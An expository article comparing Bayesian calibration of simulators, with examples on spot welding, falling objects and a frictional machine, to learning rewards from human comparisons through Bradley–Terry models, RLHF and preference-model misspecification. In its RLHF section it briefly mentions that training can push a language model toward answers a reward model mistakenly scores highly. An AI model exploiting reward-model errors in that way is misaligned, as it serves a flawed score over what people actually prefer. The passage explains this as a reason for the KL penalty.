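# How far learning a reward from human preferences resembles calibrating a simulator

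## Calibrating a simulator and learning a reward from comparisons

In statistics, calibration means adjusting a simulator's unknown parameters until its output fits measurements of the real system. A simulator is any mathematical or computer model that predicts a system's output from known inputs and unknown parameters, such as a climate model or a program that computes how a weld forms. A standard version of the procedure, Bayesian calibration, also allows for the simulator being wrong. Reward learning comes from machine learning. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a function that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

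Learning a reward from comparisons resembles calibrating a simulator if we treat a formula for human choice as the simulator and the reward behind people's choices as its unknown parameter. In both cases, an analyst uses an imperfect model and noisy data to infer a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Statisticians have spent more than two decades studying how this inference goes wrong when the model is a simulator. How much of their work applies to rewards depends on how closely the two procedures match, so both need to be stated exactly.

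### Fitting a simulator while allowing for its error

Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, use resistance spot welding to illustrate the problem. Two electrodes press two sheets of metal together under a load while a direct current flows between them. The current melts the metal where the sheets meet, which then cools into a solid lump called the weld nugget. The nugget's size is a good measure of the weld's strength. Engineers can set the load and the current, so these are the control variables. They cannot measure the electrical contact resistance between the sheets, but the program that simulates the weld needs a value for it. Contact resistance is therefore a calibration parameter, an unknown input that engineers estimate by fitting the simulator's output to observations.

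Real applications usually have several such parameters. In *Bayesian Calibration of Resistance Spot Welding Models Using Temporal Process Features*, Verkens, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate two steel sheets, each 1 mm thick, under a force of 3 kN and a current of 8 kA that lasts 150 milliseconds. They leave six parameters unknown, including the thickness of the film between the sheets. They know very little about this thickness at the start, so they allow any value from 0.0001 to 0.5 mm.

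Traditionally, modelers dealt with an unknown input by trying values until the output looked right, then using the best one as if it were known. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed two improvements. Their predictions account for all sources of uncertainty, including any that remains about the parameters after fitting. Kennedy and O'Hagan also try to correct for the simulator's inadequacy, which appears as a mismatch with the data even at the best-fitting parameter values. They demonstrated the method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia and on a simulated nuclear accident.

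Their model, in the form now usual, is one line:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

For the weld, x is a setting of load and current, and z is the nugget size that an engineer measures at that setting. The term η(x, θ) is the size that the simulator computes for that setting when the contact resistance is θ. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines θ as the true or best-fitting value of the parameter. The last term, ε, is measurement error. Analysts usually assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a variance that they may also have to estimate. Kennedy and O'Hagan's original equation also multiplied η by an unknown factor, which Tuo and Wu absorb into the calibration parameters.

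The remaining term, δ(x), is the model discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the simulator at its true or best parameter value. Repeated measurements separate it from noise. If an engineer makes a hundred welds at one setting and averages the nugget sizes, the random error in the average is a tenth of that in a single measurement, but δ does not change. In spot welding, one source of discrepancy is that standard simulators leave out the flow of molten metal and so predict unrealistically high peak temperatures. Verkens and colleagues correct for this inside the simulator by raising the steel's thermal conductivity at temperatures above its melting point. They calibrate the raised value together with the contact parameters, and their statistical model has no δ. Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach instead leaves the simulator unchanged and estimates the discrepancy from data.

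Since δ is an unknown function, a Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution over functions, and the usual choice is a Gaussian process. Under a Gaussian process, the values of δ at any finite list of settings have a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies it with a mean function and a covariance function, or kernel. Setting the mean to zero expresses no opinion, before the data arrive, on whether the simulator runs high or low. A common kernel gives the values of δ at two settings the covariance

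λ exp(−d² / 2β²)

where d is the distance between the settings, λ governs how large the discrepancy tends to be, and the lengthscale β governs how fast it changes. One lengthscale apart, two values of δ have a correlation of 0.61; three lengthscales apart, the correlation is about 0.01.

Using this prior assumes that the simulator's error is smooth. Suppose the lengthscale for current is 1 kA and the simulator overstates the nugget's size by half a millimetre at 8 kA. Then it very probably overstates it by nearly as much at 8.1 kA, but the observation gives almost no information about the error at 12 kA. The prior restricts only the size and smoothness of the error, without referring to molten metal or any other physical cause.

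Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the data. Schenk and Romero (2026), in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models*, write out the steps. Given θ, the measurements scatter jointly normally around the simulator's output, and their covariance is the kernel's plus the noise variance on the diagonal. This fixes the likelihood L, the probability density of the data under given parameter values. With ψ for the kernel's settings λ and β, and s for the standard deviation of the noise, the posterior is

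p(θ, ψ, s | data) ∝ L(data | θ, ψ, s) · π(θ, ψ, s)

where π is the prior. The posterior is thus a joint distribution over the contact resistance, the character of the discrepancy and the level of noise, and for every combination of these it implies a distribution for δ itself. An analyst gets more from it than a best value with an error bar. It also shows which values of θ go with which shapes of δ: a high resistance with a simulator that overshoots, perhaps, and a low one with a simulator that undershoots.

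Computing the posterior usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws samples from a distribution too complicated to write down. Schenk and Romero put the number of steps for their problems at around a hundred thousand. A simulator that takes an hour per run is too slow for this, so analysts replace it with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to examples of its output. The emulator is often a second Gaussian process, which serves a different purpose from the one on δ. According to Collins and colleagues, many analysts now fit the emulator first and hold it fixed during calibration.

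Schenk and Romero show what the discrepancy term δ does in a small example with artificial data. The task is to estimate gravitational acceleration g from the time t that an object takes to fall from height h, using the textbook simulator t = √(2h/g) and a uniform prior for g between 7 and 12 m/s². They generated the data from a different law, one for an object that air slows down, such as a leaf. Without δ, the most probable value of g was near 7.8 m/s², well below the real 9.8. The sampling algorithm had converged and the fitted curve was close to the data, so neither check revealed the error. With δ, the estimate of the noise fell because δ accounted for the mismatch, and the posterior for g widened enough to include the real value.

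The second analysis was a modest success, since it no longer excluded the right answer, but it did not determine that answer precisely. The example also uses constructed data, which is how its makers knew that 7.8 was wrong. Collins and colleagues make the same division when they review the field. In their account, Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework remains the benchmark for prediction within the range of the data but has serious drawbacks when the goal is to learn the parameter itself.

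### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

The standard way to learn a reward for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a network already trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and take it through three stages.

Developers first train the network on answers that people wrote as examples of good behaviour. This supervised stage teaches it to follow instructions, but good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. People often find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

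The next stage therefore collects comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. In it, a person asked who the president of South Africa is. One answer named Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second.

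To get from such choices to a reward, one needs a choice model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each choice for a given reward function. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let x now stand for the prompt, and let r(x, y) be the reward of answer y, a number that expresses how good the answer is for the person concerned. Then

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = F( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with F(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

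Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so under this model the probability of choosing the Ramaphosa answer is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Equal rewards would give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. The natural logarithm of the odds always equals the difference in reward.

In practice nobody has the rewards, only the choices, so the calculation has to run backwards. Given n comparisons in which raters preferred answer yᵢ⁺ to answer yᵢ⁻ for prompt xᵢ, maximum likelihood selects the function r that makes the observed choices most probable. That is the function that maximises

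(1/n) Σᵢ log F( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

A candidate r that puts the preferred answer 1.5 ahead scores log 0.82, or −0.20, on that comparison, and one that puts it 1.5 behind scores −1.70. Fitting therefore raises the rewards of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, but disagreement among raters limits the gap. If 18 raters in 100 choose the Zuma answer, widening the gap much beyond 1.5 lowers the score on those 18 comparisons by more than it raises the score on the other 82.

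Today the function r is usually a neural network, called the reward model. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with a new layer that returns a single number, and train the whole network on batches of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which the body of the network stays fixed. The body turns each prompt and answer into a list of features (4,096 in the language model LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Estimating the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features.

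In the last stage, the language model itself learns from the reward model. Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy π, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt. A training algorithm, in the early large systems mostly proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after the supervised stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref would seldom give. The positive number τ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because training can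 otherwise push the policy towards answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

This makes the effect of τ easy to compute. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1.5. With τ = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward one 82 per cent of the time that it gives either, which is also the rate at which raters preferred it. With τ = 0.5, the share rises to 95 per cent. With τ = 0.1, the odds are more than three million to one. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy choose the higher-reward answer almost every time, even though nearly a fifth of raters preferred the other.

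Much current practice changes this pipeline but keeps the choice model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, solves the last formula for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model, but they still make the same assumption about how people choose. Another variant uses a language model instead of human raters to compare answers. For mathematics and programming, many developers now use automatic checkers that mark an answer right or wrong, so there is no latent reward to infer. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human feedback, because a checker captures a narrow kind of quality and cannot measure helpfulness or tone.

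### Identifiability, misspecification and two senses of "calibration"

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The absolute level of a reward is not identifiable from comparisons. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 imply the same 82 per cent chance that a rater prefers the first answer as rewards of 102 and 100.5, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the preference probabilities either. This ambiguity is harmless because the constants also cancel out of the optimal policy.

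The scale of the reward is also partly a convention. Some versions of the choice model multiply the reward difference by a number for the rater's reliability, and doubling that number while halving every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities. The scale still matters, because halving the rewards while keeping τ fixed doubles the penalty's weight relative to the rewards. The data leave a more serious gap in simulator calibration. According to *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026), the distribution of the physical data generally doesn't determine even the calibration parameter.

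A different failure is misspecification, in which none of a model's possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, odds multiply, so if raters prefer answer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by nine to one, or 90 per cent of the time. If real raters prefer A to C only 60 per cent of the time, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three figures. Maximum likelihood still returns rewards, but they are a compromise among the comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind make the estimates more precise but don't remove the misspecification.

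An identifiable parameter can still be estimated wrongly. In Schenk and Romero's first analysis of the falling object, the data determined g quite precisely, but the value was wrong because the simulator left out air resistance. Adding δ makes the statistical model broad enough to contain the truth, but that breadth also lets different values of g fit the data about equally well.

Besides fitting parameters, "calibration" can mean probability calibration, where events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. A reward model is calibrated in this sense if, among all the pairs for which it implies an 82 per cent preference, raters choose the favoured answer in about 82 per cent. Collins and colleagues use both senses in one review. They devote a section to Bayesian model calibration, and elsewhere say that a fully Bayesian treatment can give "better-calibrated prediction intervals",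 meaning that the share of 95 per cent intervals containing the outcome is closer to 95 per cent.

Neither property implies the other. An engineer can calibrate a simulator to the available data and still get intervals that miss most new measurements. Conversely, a reward model that gives every answer the same score contains no information about what anyone prefers, but its probabilities are perfectly calibrated if the two answers in each pair appear in random order. It gives the first answer a probability of one half of winning, and the first answer wins half the time.

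## Which part of one problem corresponds to which part of the other

The table pairs each term of Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation with its counterpart in reward learning. The pairing is a reconstruction, since searches of the web and preprints found no one who draws the analogy explicitly.

| Calibrating a simulator | Learning a reward | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control input x, such as load and current | Comparison query: a prompt with two answers, A and B | Currents lie on a scale, while texts do not |
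| Simulator η | Choice model | Tested physics, against a disputed assumption about people |
| Calibration parameter θ | Reward function r | A few numbers, against a number for every possible answer |
| Discrepancy δ(x) | Bounded rationality, δ(A, B) | Bounded rationality includes errors that do not simply add |
| Measurement error ε | Randomness in choice | ε has a variance of its own |
| Measurement z | The rater's choice | A size in millimetres, against one of two options |

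Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2018) assume that human decisions approximate the optimal policy for some decision problem. They describe the usual task as starting from a reward with unknown parameters θ, a prior for θ and a record of behaviour. This has the form of a calibration problem, with the optimal policy in place of the welding program.

For comparisons, adding a discrepancy to the Bradley–Terry model gives

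logit P(A over B) = β[r(A) − r(B)] + δ(A, B)

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A, logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and β is the rater's reliability. With β = 1 and δ = 0, this is the model that developers normally fit. The two answers about South Africa's president have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. If raters dislike the better answer's advice to check a recent source, and this makes δ −0.7, the log-odds fall from 1.5 to 0.8 and the share of raters who choose the better answer falls from 82 to 69 per cent. A developer who leaves out δ will estimate a reward gap of 0.8.

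### Queries, rewards and random choice

The row for control inputs matches best. Engineers choose which welds to make and developers choose which answers to compare, and in both cases a poor selection leaves regions where the data provide little information. A smooth prior for δ is harder to define for answers than for welds, because a kernel for δ(A, B) needs a distance between two pairs of texts, while a kernel for the weld needs only the distance between two currents. An analyst could compute the distance between pairs from features inside a language model, but the prior would then treat errors as similar wherever the model represents the texts similarly, which may not be where people make similar mistakes.

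The unknowns also differ in kind, since contact resistance is one number that applies at every load and current, whereas a reward function assigns a number to each answer. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, the simulator is rigid, and the flexible function δ absorbs whatever the simulator cannot fit. Standard reward learning has no δ, and r is the flexible function, so r absorbs any systematic rater error that some reward function can reproduce.

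Randomness enters the two models differently as well. Imagine that a rater forms a private score

β[r(A) − r(B)] + δ(A, B) + e

where e is a random error from the standard logistic distribution, and picks A whenever the score is positive. The probability of picking A is then exactly the one in the log-odds formula. The score plays the part of the engineer's measurement, but the developer sees only its sign. An engineer can repeat a weld and estimate the noise in millimetres. Repeating a comparison yields only a percentage, from which nobody can recover the size of the error separately from the size of the reward gap.

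Preference data determine only the product of β, the raters' reliability, and the scale of the reward r. An 82 per cent majority could come from careless people with a strong preference or careful people with a weak one. For this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) leave the equivalent of β out of most of their analysis in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They note that it can still be useful when the fitting procedure penalises something besides wrong predictions, because rescaling the reward may change that penalty and changing β does not. Comparing raters can reveal the ratio of their reliabilities, but only if the analyst assumes that they share one reward function on one scale.

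The multiplier in Kennedy and O'Hagan's original equation looks like β. In Tuo and Wu's notation, that equation makes the real system's average response

ρη(x, θ) + δ(x)

But ρ and θ need not be confounded in the way that β and r are. The welding program computes sizes in millimetres, and a change in contact resistance will generally alter the sizes at some currents more than at others, while a change in ρ multiplies them all equally. If δ were zero, we could therefore distinguish the two by measuring at several currents. We could not do this for a simulator of the form η(x, θ) = θg(x), because only the product ρθ affects the output. Reward learning always has this problem, because any multiple of a candidate reward function is also a candidate.

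### What "bounded rationality" covers

A simulator's discrepancy usually has several causes. *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a page in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, lists simplified physics, missing features, mismatched scales, numerical approximation and uncertain starting conditions. A single δ represents all of them, and according to the same page it has no true value because it is a simple stand-in for a complicated difference. "Bounded rationality" is a similar collective term for random error, systematic bias, false beliefs and failure to consider some of the options. The additive formula handles some of these much better than others.

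Random error belongs mainly in β. A rater whose judgment is slightly noisy on every comparison has a lower β, and δ can stay at zero. Inattention is harder to represent with β. Suppose a rater clicks at random on one comparison in ten and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The log-odds drop by 0.20 at a reward gap of 1.5 and by 2.18 at a gap of 5. No single β reproduces both drops. A suitable δ could, but its size would depend on the reward, which the analyst does not know.

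δ is best at representing systematic bias. If raters favour whichever answer appears first, δ adds a constant to the log-odds of choosing that answer. With a constant of 0.3, they would choose the first of two equally good answers 57 per cent of the time. If they favour long answers, δ(A, B) is the difference between a bonus for A's length and a bonus for B's. Since δ may take a different value for every pair, it can reproduce any pattern of preference in a fixed list of comparisons, including the intransitive ones that no reward function fits. But this flexibility makes bias hard to separate from reward. A length bonus, for example, has the same form as a reward, so a reward model without δ can absorb it completely.

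In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed actions), Steinhardt and Evans calculate what happens when an analyst treats a bias as random error. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. After six days of delay, a model that assumes she acts optimally apart from random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she then finishes it, the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it began.

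The alternative model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards much more weight than later ones. Under this model, the inferred probability that Alice doesn't care never gets close to 1. An additive δ could also reproduce her behaviour, as a bonus for waiting that vanishes on the last day. But it would describe those nine days without explaining them, so it would not predict what she does with a different deadline or a more tedious task. The discounting model can predict this because its parameter describes a cause of her behaviour.

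A fixed additive term δ cannot account for false beliefs in general. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this would infer that they like walks. Suppose the person thought the café had a 90 per cent chance of being open. The belief then adds 1.8 to the apparent value of the trip if a coffee is worth 2 units of reward, and 3.6 if it is worth 4. The error is proportional to the reward the observer wants to infer, so no fixed δ can match both cases, although one could be chosen to match either after the fact. Representing the belief properly requires a planner, which maps reward functions to behaviour.

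Simulator error can depend on the parameter θ in the same way. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, marks the discrepancy with a subscript θ to show this dependence, which other work often leaves out. He also objects to Kennedy and O'Hagan's use of the same prior for the discrepancy at every value of θ.

The fourth kind of error concerns which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices. In their general formula, the probability of choosing option c is exp(βr(c)) divided by the sum of the same expression over a choice set C. If the cheap pack is missing from the shopper's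 set, she buys the flashy one with probability 1 whatever her rewards, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite δ can represent them.

Freedman and colleagues simulated what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. The person demonstrated the best path from a limited set across a 20 × 20 grid containing lava, and the robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers sorted the mismatches between the sets into five classes and ran 24 cases of each. The median loss of true reward was zero in every class, so a wrong assumption often did no harm. In one class, though, the mean loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In that class, each set contained paths that the other lacked, and the best path was only in the robot's set. The person's choice could then be the worst path in the robot's set, and the robot would infer the opposite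 of the true reward.

They suggest that designers assume too large a choice set when in doubt. The main advantage is avoiding an occasional disaster, since the average benefit in the favourable class was only 0.04. Assuming too large a set can still cause errors, as it did for the robot that misread the peanut purchase. Comparisons of two displayed answers largely avoid the problem of misjudging the choice set, because the developer knows which options the rater received, but the problem returns if the rater stops reading after the first answer.

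### The choice model as a simulator

The weakest match in the table is between the simulator and the choice model. Plumlee writes that a simulator differs from an ordinary regression in its structure, which comes from the science of the system. A statistician cannot simply add terms until the fit improves. The equations for heat and electric current in a weld have passed tests unrelated to welding, so an analyst has reason to trust the simulator's general form even where δ is large.

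A choice model has much less support. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, and that the real relationship can be very complicated. The logistic form has a history in economics and psychology, where it is known as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. But the rule doesn't specify which quantity people compare, and researchers disagree about that.

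Knox and colleagues studied the question for short clips of an agent's behaviour, such as a few moves of a vehicle. Most earlier work assumed that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during each clip. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car that avoids such a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second clip's partial return, but the crash doesn't lower the first's because it happens after the clip ends. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to hit the wall.

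They proposed instead that people compare regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip that begins in state s₀ and ends in state s_T is

V*(s₀) − [ Σr + V*(s_T) ]

where Σr is the partial return and V*(s) is the largest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. Suppose every step costs 1 and an agent stands ten steps from its goal. After two steps towards the goal, eight remain, and the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. After two steps away, twelve remain, and the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The partial return is −2 in both cases, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people choose the clip that approaches the goal.

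The choice model also affects what can be learned from the data. Adding the same number to the reward for every step leaves the difference in partial return between two equally long clips unchanged, but it can change which policy is best. For example, if the reward for each step rises from −1 to 1, the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not be. The proof assumes that people judge by regret, which requires them to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it.

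To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid a small amount for most moves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

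Each model's score was its average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed preference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the observed preference of about 0.54 under partial return and 0.57 under regret. Regret described the preferences better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

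Next, they fitted reward functions to the human preferences and computed the best policy for each. With roughly 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. If anything, the comparison favored partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips solely to help that model. Without those clips, it led to driving worse than random moves.

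The researchers could test the choice model separately from the reward because they had supplied the reward. Engineers do something similar when they test a welding program on metal with known contact resistance. Raters who compare a language model's answers use their own standards, so developers have no known reward to check the choice model against. The result therefore supports the regret model for people who have learned the rules of a small game, but it is weaker evidence about how raters judge prose.

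The dispute makes no difference for many comparisons of prose. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models coincide when the clips start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and end in states after which no reward follows. Then V*(s_T) is zero for both clips and V*(s₀) cancels. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the rater judges them as the end of the exchange. The last condition fails for two replies in the middle of a conversation, because a rater may prefer the reply that leads to a better continuation.

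Regret also has a weakness, which *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One path incurs a penalty of 1 and ends at the left edge; the other incurs a penalty of 2 and makes progress towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the path to the left edge. A learning system that uses the real layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, can fit this choice only by assigning a large reward to the left edge, even though the choice came from a false belief.

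Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return,

Σr + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is the future reward that the person expects from the clip's final state, correctly or not. In the treasure example, the learner can now explain the choice by a high V at the left edge and leave the reward there unchanged. In the log-odds formula, V enters as an additive term:

δ(A, B) = β[ V(end of A) − V(end of B) ]

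This δ depends only on where each clip ends, so it is far more restricted than one that can take any value for any pair of clips. That restriction makes it possible to separate goals from beliefs using the data.

They prove that if some pair of functions r and V reproduces a person's preferences between clips, then r alone expresses the person's preferences over complete futures, even when V reflects false beliefs. The method would also recover a suitable reward from people who judge by partial return, because V can then be zero everywhere. The theorem applies only if the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue under one consistent picture of the world, mistaken or not. In that picture, a clip must have only a temporary effect on what happens later. This excludes someone who believes that one clip leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure.

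## Why calibration cannot separate a parameter from model error by data alone

Kennedy and O'Hagan's δ may be any function of the control input x, without the kind of restriction that Marklund and Van Roy place on theirs. With that much freedom, the model can match reality at every value of the calibration parameter, so one cannot tell from measurements alone which value is right. An engineer who wants the contact resistance itself, and not just a forecast of nugget sizes, needs another source of information.

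### A perfect fit at every parameter value

Let ζ(x) be the real system's average response at input x. Now pick any θ at all and define

δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ)

Then η(x, θ) + δ(x) equals ζ(x) exactly. O’Hagan (2016) concludes from this in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* that unlimited observations would give us the function ζ within the range of the data, but θ could still in principle be anything.

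A Bayesian analysis has the same problem, because the measurements depend on θ and δ only through their sum. Suppose the priors for θ and δ are independent, and the data are so plentiful that they fix ζ at every measured input. The posterior is then

p(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · π_δ( ζ − η(·, θ) )

where π_δ is the prior density of the discrepancy at those inputs. Both factors on the right are priors, and the data only supply the function ζ that enters the second one. An analyst still gets a posterior for θ, perhaps even a narrow one. But every θ fits perfectly, so the differences in posterior probability between them come entirely from what the analyst assumed about θ and δ.

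Large simulators also often have so many parameters that quite different settings produce almost identical output, a problem that O'Hagan, like others, calls equifinality. This would make the parameters hard to estimate even if the simulator were perfect, and when it is not, it makes θ even harder to separate from δ.

### A machine that loses work to friction

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, worked through an example so simple that every error is visible. A machine turns effort x into work, and the simulator computes the work as βx, where β now stands for the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is

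ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true efficiency, β, is 0.65. This is the slope of the real curve at zero effort, where the losses vanish, so its correct value doesn't depend on how well the simulator fits. At an effort of 4, a machine without friction would produce 2.60 units of work, while the real one produces 2.17. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives 2.17, but so does 0.57 with −0.11, or even an absurd efficiency of 2 with −5.83.

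Suppose first that the analyst leaves out δ, as many people do. Estimating β is then ordinary linear regression through the origin. O'Hagan gives the results for three ranges of effort and increasing numbers of measurements, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
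| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate is three standard deviations below the truth with 11 measurements and more than six below with 91. The estimate hardly changes, but the standard deviation falls by more than half, so the extra data make the analyst more confident of a wrong value. One entry, 0.656, is close to the truth only by chance, since further measurements in the same range pull the estimate down towards 0.605.

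The estimates in the three columns also differ. The ratio of work to effort falls from nearly 0.65 at very low effort to 0.50 at an effort of 6, and each estimate is a kind of average of this ratio over the range the analyst measured. Two laboratories with unlimited data from different ranges would therefore report different efficiencies for the same machine, both with no apparent uncertainty. Analysts might not notice the problem in a plot of their data, because many measurements are needed to distinguish the curvature from noise.

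O'Hagan's other example has two parameters. An object placed in a hot medium heats up, then cools along with the medium. The simulator gives its temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), while the true temperature is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). The true initial heating rate, θ₁, is 10. θ₂ controls the cooling, but the real object doesn't cool exponentially, so O'Hagan has to choose how to define the parameter's true value. He derives 0.413 from the real curve at its point of inflection.

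With 91 measurements between times 0.1 and 1, the estimates are 10.57 (0.11) for θ₁ and 0.159 (0.049) for θ₂. Measuring between 0.4 and 4 instead gives 12.77 (0.19) and 0.401 (0.033). The later measurements correct the estimate of the cooling parameter but make the estimate of the heating rate much worse. The fit to early data also predicts a maximum temperature of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the real maximum is 12.17.

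### What a discrepancy term adds

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan next added a discrepancy term to the model of the machine and gave it a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer tightened around a wrong value as data accumulated, but O'Hagan reports that it still missed the true value of 0.65.

The prior partly explains why the estimate misses the true efficiency. At the true value of 0.65, the discrepancy has to reach −0.43 by an effort of 4, whereas at 0.57 it stays between about +0.05 and −0.11. A Gaussian process centred on zero generally gives a higher density to the smaller function, which pushes the estimate towards 0.57. This prior allows errors of either sign, so it poorly describes a machine with friction, whose losses always have the same sign and grow with effort.

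Including the discrepancy δ did improve prediction within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, the machine produces 0.907 units of work. Without δ, the regression on 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4 predicted 0.857, which is nearly three standard deviations too low, given a standard deviation of about 0.018 for the fitted line. With δ, the prediction was correct and became more precise with more data. The analyst doesn't need the right β for this, because measurements on either side of 1.5 determine the sum βx + δ(x) there.

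At an effort of 6, the true output is 3.00 and the regression without δ predicts 3.43, about six standard deviations too high. The version with δ gives a wide interval, which O'Hagan judged acceptable at 6 but increasingly unreliable at higher efforts. More data does not help, because it all comes from efforts below 4. Many lengthscales beyond the data, the expected discrepancy returns to zero and the prediction is just the simulator's output at the estimated β.

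In this example, using the true β without correcting for the missing friction makes extrapolation worse. At an effort of 6, where the true output is 3.00, the simulator predicts 3.90 with the true β of 0.65 and 3.43 with the biased estimate. The biased estimate is closer because it partly compensates for the missing friction. One reason to want physical parameters rather than settings that merely tune the fit is that they should extrapolate better, but good extrapolation also requires the discrepancy at the new input.

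To do better on β, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used what anyone would know about a machine. They required the Gaussian process to satisfy

- δ(0) = 0, since no effort produces no work
- δ′(0) = 0, since losses are negligible at very low effort
- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, since losses grow with effort

where δ′ is the slope of the discrepancy. The condition on the slope at zero does most to separate β from δ. If the simulator's error has no slope at zero, β must equal the slope of the real curve there, and data at low efforts can determine that slope. An efficiency of 0.57 would need a discrepancy with a slope of 0.08 at zero, which the prior now excludes. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that they recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this sort.

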